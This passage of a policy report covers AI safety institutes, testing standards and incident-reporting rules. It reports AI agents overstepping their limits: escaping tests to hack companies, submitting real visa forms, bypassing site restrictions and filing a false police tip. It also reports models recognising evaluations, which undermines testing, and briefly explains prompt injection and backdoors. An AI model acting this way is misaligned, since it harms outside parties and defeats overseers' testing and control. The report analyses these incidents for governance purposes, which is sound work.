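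The network is also informal because a more formal one would need funding. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes joint funding, which could pay for a secretariat and help poorer members take part in working groups. It also suggests that the network lend its technical expertise to larger forums such as the United Nations, which include many more countries but move slowly. A permanent secretariat would make the network less dependent on AISI's staff and on whoever is in power in London. But richer members would have to trust the secretariat with sensitive information before it could do much more than arrange meetings.

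### Have the smaller institutes found anything of their own?

The institutes have published useful advice on how to test AI, but few findings about what particular models can do. Smaller institutes published three papers at the time of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, and AISI summarised all three.

Singapore's paper is about testing complete systems. A hospital, for example, uses a product that connects a language model to patient records, instructions and other software, and the product can fail even if the model performs well alone. The Singaporean institute recommends realistic test environments and measures of how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. It would combine fixed rules, AI graders and human judges. This partly answers critics who complained in 2024 that institutes tested models in isolation.

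Canada's institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they can about a test's purpose and method, but withhold test questions that might leak into a model's training data and details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. The United States, one of the network's most important members, would have to change its practice considerably to follow this rule, because the White House has kept even the procedure of its testing framework secret.

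INESIA's paper addresses the shortage of time, computing power, access and expertise at most institutes. It advises them to ask first who will use the result and what finding would change that person's decision, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. The advice is sound for choosing between many possible projects, but a light test may miss a danger that a more thorough one would find, as AISI's warning about low-budget evaluations implies.

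Australia's first publication is also a framework, though the Gradient Institute did the study. The framework describes the risks when one organisation's AI agents deal with agents that belong to customers, suppliers or strangers. The subject is important, and the larger institutes have mostly tested agents working alone.

Singapore has come closer to an independent finding. In late 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which works with Singapore's institute, brought together people from nine Asian countries to test four language models for cultural bias. They worked in English and in their own languages, and found stereotypes that an English-speaking tester might well have missed. A country as small as Singapore could hardly compete with AISI on cyber ranges, but it can test for this kind of bias better than AISI can.

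The short list of public findings may understate what the institutes do, since some of their work goes privately to ministers or developers. But being new explains little for institutes that opened in 2024, because Britain's had published substantial evaluations within about a year of its launch. Britain's institute had far more money and, more importantly, early access to models, which developers have little reason to give to ten separate governments. The Australian institute's agreements with developers will show whether a smaller country can get the same access. If the planned law passes, the Australian institute will no longer have to rely on those agreements alone.

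### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants an agreement that reaches beyond the network. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on his four principles of human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

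According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Burnham first promised in September to seek a global deal, presenting Britain as an honest broker. Two days after that article appeared, Politico revealed that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from Britain's institute.

The G20 has a large advantage over the network because China and India are members. The United States and the European Union are members too, so the governments with the most influence over frontier developers would all take part. Singapore and Kenya belong to the network but not to the G20, so Britain would have to invite them. The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. A text that the United States and China both accept might commit them to very little, especially on independent checks, since each government would worry that foreign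 inspectors could learn its companies' secrets.

The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and The Straits Times reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. This avoids Britain-only rules that might drive developers away. It also means that Burnham will ask other governments to support independent checks on AI companies while British law does not yet require any company to give AISI access.

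## What standards do the institutes write, and who has to follow them?

Nearly everything the AI safety institutes write is voluntary. They publish guidance on managing the risks of AI systems and testing models, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The guidance gains legal force only when, for example, a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute.

People use the word "standard" for four rather different kinds of document:

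| Kind | Example | The institutes' part | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework (how an organisation finds and handles risks) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST wrote it; its AI centre drafts guidance on particular dangers | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| Measurement method (how to run and report a test) | The international network's guide for outside testers | They write it | Nobody |
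| Code of practice (what companies in one industry promise to do) | The EU's code for general-purpose AI | The EU AI Office organised the drafting | Companies that sign, though the law behind it applies to the others too |
| Formal standard (a text that a recognised standards body has adopted) | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | They supply drafts and expertise | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it |

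Araujo and colleagues distinguished developing standards, as the Japanese and American institutes did, from setting standards that feed into regulation, as the EU did.

### Risk management frameworks

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before the United States announced its institute. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible for what), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure the risks found, and manage them in order of priority.

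NIST's framework has to suit a hospital buying a diagnostic tool as well as a company training a frontier model, so it sets no thresholds that a system must meet. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A company could follow every step, record that its model might help people build weapons, and still release it.

NIST also writes "profiles", which adapt the framework to one use. It published one on generative AI in July 2024, and its AI page now lists a concept note for another on critical infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, so such guidance can also change with the government.

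The American institute's own guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, is narrower and more demanding. In drafts issued in July 2024 and January 2025, its staff advised developers whose models might help with weapons or cyberattacks to predict how people might misuse a planned model, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, and hold the model back until the risk was under control. After release, the developer should watch for misuse and publish what it can. Unlike the general framework, this guidance ties the decision to release a model to a measurement of risk, though the developer still chooses what level is acceptable.

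Developers have written their own safety policies to fill that gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests models, found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a policy, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models comes from its own policy, which it can rewrite.

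### Methods for testing a model

The institutes have the most to contribute on measurement. In January 2026 the American centre published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and grades. The international network's July 2026 guide builds on that draft. According to AISI, the guide covers how to define a test's purpose, choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best (elicitation), keep logs and find bugs.

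Test scores from different institutes are hard to compare. Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and get different scores because one allowed more attempts or used a stricter grader. Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model can solve half of a large pool of tasks, and two institutes each test it on 100 tasks drawn at random from the pool. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The scores would therefore differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty, even if neither institute made a mistake. A reader who sees only the two scores might conclude that the model had changed.

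The Japanese and Singaporean guides are mainly for companies that build products on someone else's model. Japan's 2024 evaluation guide lists ten aspects of safety to check, including harmful output, privacy and robustness. In 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority consulted on a "starter kit" for testing applications, which covered four common problems: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A company can start using either guide with a few engineers.

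### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding standard for frontier models. Independent experts wrote it in a process organised by the EU AI Office, with about a thousand participants. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk" under the AI Act.

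Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and report the results to the AI Office. In most cases they must also use independent outside testers.

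OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and a company outside the code has to show by other adequate means that it meets its duties under the Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

The code does not specify which tests count as state of the art, which gives the institutes some influence. If ten governments publish an agreed way to run and report a benchmark, a company that did much less would struggle to convince the AI Office that its methods were the best available. The network's guide could therefore affect what the AI Office accepts, although it is addressed to outside testers and has no legal force.

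### Formal standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate concerns the company's procedures and is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

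At ISO, national standards bodies vote, and a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The British Standards Institution casts Britain's vote, so AISI has to persuade its experts like anyone else. Developing a standard often takes about three years. To speed this up, NIST began in 2025 to write "zero drafts", early texts on testing and other subjects that it gives to standards bodies as a starting point.

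In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations that work together, are writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request, covering high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications. They missed their first deadline, in April 2025. These standards carry more legal weight because, if the Commission accepts one and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the Act. Until a European standard covers general-purpose models, their developers can rely on the code of practice.

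### From a laboratory test to a standard

A test that starts in one institute's laboratory would have to go through roughly these steps before a company had to use it:

1. Researchers build a task and a way to score it. For example, they might ask an AI agent to set up accounts for a new employee and check whether it shows a password to the wrong person.
2. Other institutes repeat the test on the same model with their own staff and computers. If the scores differ, the testers look for the reason.
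3. They write up the procedure that gave consistent results as a recommended practice.
4. A standards body turns the practice into a formal text, which its members debate and adopt.
5. A customer, regulator or legislature refers to the text in a contract or law.

The international network's joint testing exercises show how much work the second step takes. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

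Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Its main part tested whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, and five kinds of harm, including violent crime and privacy breaches. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

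The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language. The testers learned that a literal translation can spoil a prompt, because a crime or an insult that makes sense in one country may mean little in another. Human graders also needed clearer instructions. If an institute only ran an English test through translation software, it could easily conclude that a model was safe when the prompts had just been badly translated.

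### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Nine members took part, all except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report, divides the work into two strands. Singapore led one on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the other on cybersecurity. The testers ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They examined the first strand's results in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean.

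The participants cared more about how to test agents than about how the models scored. An agent takes many actions in a row, so two tests can differ in more places than they could with a single answer. The cyber testers examined how the wording of the prompts affected the results, and looked at bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers the agents worked on. Such a bug can make a task impossible, and a careless tester would then record the model as incapable.

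The exercise led to at least one new test. Participants noticed that agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them, whereas most earlier research had concentrated on attackers. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then tested agents on 12 routine office tasks, covering five types of leak, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Some tasks checked whether an agent recognised a password as sensitive, and others whether it could tell colleagues from outsiders.

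However, the exercise is weaker evidence that many countries can reproduce a result than its list of nine participants suggests. Only three members, including the European Commission's AI Office, ran the cyber evaluations, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Translating prompts or commenting on a draft is useful, but it does not repeat the experiment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore recorded separately whether each member had helped design the test and whether it had run the models itself in each of the three exercises. The study found no published joint exercise by the network after July 2025.

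The agent tests have therefore completed the second step and part of the third. The July 2026 guide covers evaluation in general, and the members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of recommendations.

### Britain's priorities of October 2026

The British government wants AISI to do more of this work. Andy Burnham told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that Britain would work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October the AI minister announced that AISI would publish its first list of priorities that afternoon (Narayan, 2026, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

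The AI Security Institute argued that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It was especially concerned about risks that now appear during development. This is a new focus for standards work, since most of the institutes' guides are about testing a model that already exists, often shortly before release. Those guides would do little about an agent that breaks out of a company's own experiment.

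Narayan began his speech with Britain's first factory inspectors. The government appointed four of them in 1833, for thousands of mills, because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Unlike those inspectors, who could enter the mills, AISI's staff have no right to enter an AI company.

### Is it too early to write standards?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, described the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature" in its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Its members have an interest in saying this because they would have to obey any binding standard, but such doubts are also common outside the industry. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the broadcaster NPR, describes questions about the testers'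 science and independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them.

AISI's experience with Zero Energy, the cyber range that two models now beat every time, supports the doubters. If a committee had spent three years agreeing to make that range the official test, the test would no longer have distinguished between strong models by the time it was adopted. A company could also cite passing an outdated standard as proof of safety.

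Waiting is a problem because companies and regulators need some measure now. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lawmakers chose this measure partly because anyone with the training records can calculate it. But a newer model can be more dangerous than an older one that took more computation to train. Companies' own thresholds address danger more directly, but each company sets its own.

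AISI expects that agreeing on methods will make evaluations easier to compare and so improve the science. If that is right, waiting for the science to mature before agreeing on anything would slow scientific progress.

Much of this disagreement goes away if standards bodies start with procedure. Testers already know enough for a standard to require that reports give the model version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the known bugs. These rules will still make sense when the tasks have changed. Specific tasks and pass marks belong in documents that an institute can replace within weeks. It is harder to settle who decides what score is too dangerous. Better measurement will not answer that, because it is a choice about how much risk the public should bear.

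### When the model recognises the test

Even a careful procedure relies on the model behaving in much the same way when nobody is testing it, and this assumption is getting weaker. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it tends to behave, in 96% of cases, compared with 85% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

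A tester might set aside the runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, and judge it on the rest. If those made up 96% of 500 runs, only 20 would remain. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, the true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The remaining runs may also be unusual in some way, and the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

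Emissions regulators faced a simpler version of this problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed official tests because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced pollution until the test was over. Engineers had programmed those cars to cheat. An AI model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would, but the tester cannot tell from the score whether it did.

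Standardisation can make this worse, because a published test that every institute runs in the same form is easier for models to recognise, and developers may train on it by accident. The Canadian institute's advice to publish the method but withhold some of the questions helps a little. A standard could also require testers to report, alongside the model's score, how often it suspected it was being tested, and to repeat some of the tests in settings taken from ordinary use. For now, a formal standard for measuring what a model can do seems much more realistic than one for measuring whether it will behave well.

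### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Procurement is the quickest way to make guidance compulsory, because a buyer can put a condition in a contract without a new law. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information began as technical advice, but the US defence department made it compulsory for contractors that handle such information. Several contractors have paid settlements after the Justice Department accused them of falsely claiming to comply. A government could require AI testing in the same way, though a developer with plenty of other customers might decline the contract.

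A standard can also affect whether a company is held liable after something goes wrong. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the injured person's lawyer can point to published guidance that the company ignored. A company can still be found negligent if it followed common practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. Legislatures can also name a standard in law. A 2025 Texas AI law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

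California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary NIST practice can therefore become enforceable against a company that has adopted it, which may lead companies to promise less. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

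Britain has not yet used any of these ways to give force to AISI's work. The UK government's strategy for digital standards, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), presents standards as a complement to regulation that can also reduce red tape. The MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want more. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the current rules, including independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and liability. The government has promised to support organisations that check companies' claims about how they develop and test AI, with details to follow "in the coming months", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

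## What counts as an AI incident, and who must report it?

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. But the laws define an incident narrowly, and none of the escapes and hacks by AI agents in 2026 clearly met the definitions. The US federal government has demanded immediate disclosure of such events, although no federal statute clearly requires it.

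### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The most detailed definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in mid-October. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, breaking explicit or implicit limits set by the operator. An event counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, and even if it affects nobody outside the company.

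Under the existing US definition, a cybersecurity incident is an event that, without lawful authority, damages or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. Violations of law or security policies also count. The agencies call an event a control incident if an AI system is its source and a cybersecurity incident if a system or its information is its target, so one event can be both.

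| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A spy steals a model's weights | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agents leave a test and hack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An agent moves a company's money without permission | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak files | No | Yes |

The agencies' examples of control incidents outside computing include agents that operate machinery without authority or contact strangers. The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest, because the older definition also covers breaches of "acceptable use policies", and an agent that sends messages it should not send may well breach such a policy.

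### Why an attacker's instructions do not count

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent reads and obeys them. An attacker can also build a backdoor into a model during training, so that a secret cue makes it misbehave. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed by the attacker, so they do not count those actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

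This makes sense because the two problems need different remedies. If hidden text persuades an agent to email customer records to a criminal, the company has to find the attacker and restrict what the agent reads or may send. If the agent sends the records without any prompting, the developer has to find out whether training gave the model that tendency, and every other copy of the model might do the same. A single count of both kinds of event would be a poor measure of how often models overstep by themselves.

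But a company often won't know the cause in the first hours, and the people whose records leaked suffer the same harm whatever the cause. A reporting scheme therefore has to accept a first report that leaves the cause open. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is looking at a wider range of events, including hacks and jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards).

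### Near misses and severity scores

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, an agent might find a password that would let it out of a test network, but a monitor stops it before it can use the password. The company still learns that it left a password accessible and that the agent looked for it.

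An agent that escapes but harms nobody has already caused a control incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents by harm instead, and would call the same escape a near miss because it could have caused harm but did not. Anyone who adds up reports from two schemes needs to know which definition each one used.

The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores before an incident happens. They mention two factors, the agent's actions and the effect on systems inside and outside the company, but leave a common scale to future work. Two companies could therefore rate the same escape differently. China, by contrast, already grades emergencies on an official scale.

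### What NIST's workshop found missing

On 14 May 2026, two months before the escapes that summer, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its report, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's general guide to cyber incident response needs updating, and model developers lack material to help them prepare. The report also calls for work on monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents, and for clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

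NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a slide deck from the workshop, divides the planned work between attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another presentation there, distinguishes reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. A company can share a lot of safety knowledge without ever filing a formal report.

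Most reporting laws put the duty to report on the developer, but in two cases over the summer the tester was best placed to notice the problem. Anthropic explains that AISI was running the British test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people, and that it had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time. An outside laboratory was running Google's Gemini when the model hacked three companies.

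### Who has to report today

The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026. The last row is a proposal from *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025).

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
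| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
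| US federal demand (October 2026) | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Process under design | Unspecified "consequences" |
| US key practices (October 2026) | Organisations that train or test agents | Control incidents and near misses | None in law | NIST, NSA and CISA | None |
| Ortega's proposal | Providers of publicly released frontier systems | Any event that weakens a safety claim | 24 hours from discovery | A government agency | Not yet law |

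California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
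- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An agent could break into a dozen companies and copy their files without meeting any of these conditions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition. Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect in 2027 with a 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will make little difference to such cases, because both states use essentially the same definition as California.

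The EU's definition is somewhat wider, covering death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident.

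Fischer and Presta report that it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. A company might reasonably report to be safe. It might also send as little as possible, since it could dispute that it had to tell the AI Office anything.

On 9 October, the federal Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. No statute backs the demand, so it is closer to a strong request than a legal requirement. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, doesn't help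 much, because prosecutors have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access, and when an AI agent acts by itself there is no obvious person to charge.

Companies have used their discretion poorly. After OpenAI discovered that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose the three hacks by Gemini, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

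### Ortega's proposal for notice within 24 hours

Ortega, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, suggests a different trigger. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person with no security expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting.

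Any event that weakens such a claim would be an incident. If a user with no security training came close to breaking into a power company with the system's help, the developer would have to report it, even if the attack failed. The developer would notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the event. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause, with extensive access to the system and some access to its internal workings. It could then require all relevant developers, not just the one that reported, to improve their safeguards.

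Ortega takes these elements from American regulation of nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. The analogy rests on the worst case, because in each field an accident or attack could quickly kill thousands of people. That is a good reason for fast reporting, but it is less helpful for setting the threshold. Nuclear regulators know from decades of experience which kinds of fault come before a serious accident, and nobody has that experience with AI agents.

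The proposal's best feature is that the duty to report can apply before anyone is hurt. But developers would write the claims themselves, so a company could reduce what it has to report by claiming less. The agency would need to review the case before release, and Ortega's outline does not set out that review in detail. The proposal also covers only systems already released to the public, while the best-known escapes of 2026 happened during tests. The same method could extend to a company's internal use.

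A 24-hour deadline is realistic only if the first notice can be incomplete. OpenAI apologised to Australia and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. A short notice on the first day and a full account some weeks later would suit both the government and the engineers.

### What nine other industries do

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven points: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the danger had developed, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

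A single reporting channel misses information. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA learned of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

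Knowledge about AI incidents is at least as scattered. A developer has the model's logs, a testing firm may have seen the escape, and the owner of a hacked server may know only that something strange happened. Independent databases rely largely on the press and volunteers and don't have the logs. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond such databases.

An AI incident can be harder to notice than a bird strike. A pilot usually knows when the plane has hit a goose, but a company may run millions of agent sessions that nobody reads. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how long an incident can stay hidden.

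### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed some in which the model had internet access. The company noticed the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth break-in among them that dated from January. It then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no other case as severe.

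The company disclosed a milder group of cases on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

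In one case, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer recounts that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that the model never compromised its systems. This looks like a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). On 23 October, it released its study of the British testing incident.

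These reports disclose more than the law required, but Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders can't check the severity ratings without those details, which is a good reason to give a government body the full version.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

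At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia Police Department's website on unsolved murders. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. The department's system flagged the message as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

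Anthropic had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had forbidden it to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

The sensible reading of the federal definition is that this was a control incident of low severity. The model broke no explicit rule about forms, but it broke an implicit one, since an operator would plainly expect it not to invent evidence in a murder case. It is harder to say whether the action was "significant", as the definition requires. A spam filter caught the tip, but the model had no information that this would happen, and a detective who believed the message could have wasted days on it.

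The delay consists of separate periods:

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the tip to its discovery | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| From discovery to notifying the police | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |
| From notifying the police to publication | 7 to 9 October | 2 days |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for almost nine-tenths of that time. Even a rule requiring companies to report immediately on discovery would have left the police uninformed for ten weeks.

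None of the laws in the table would have required a report. A false tip that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident under California's law. New York's definition is just as narrow, and its law was not yet in force. The tip also caused none of the harms that the EU requires for a serious incident. If the state laws had applied, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline of 13 October but missed New York's 72-hour deadline of 1 October, which fell six days before the company told the police. The White House demanded immediate disclosure two days after Anthropic had told the police.

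Ortega's scheme would have required a notice by 29 September only if the scheme covered internal use and the tip weakened a claim in Anthropic's national security case, such as a claim that the company's monitoring promptly catches uninstructed actions.

Even if these duties had applied, they would not have guaranteed a call to the homicide unit. Under the laws, reports go to a state emergency office, a financial regulator or an office in Brussels. The police department was the victim, and only the voluntary American practices cover victims separately, with advice that companies coordinate with affected parties as well as notify the government. A reporting law should also cover victims separately, because the people whose systems an agent has touched may need to act long before an official reads the report.

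Another drawback of deadlines that start on discovery is that a company will have less to report if it seldom checks its transcripts. Lawmakers could require large developers to search for incidents at set intervals, or start the deadline when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a leading developer can carry out such searches, though a small one might need simpler rules.

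### Candour and liability

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguard was too weak. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write less, or to investigate in a way that keeps the findings confidential.

In their review, Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both teach an industry about its failures and hold companies responsible for them. If an agency that invites voluntary reports can also impose fines, people have a reason to stay silent. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for governments that want both learning and accountability.

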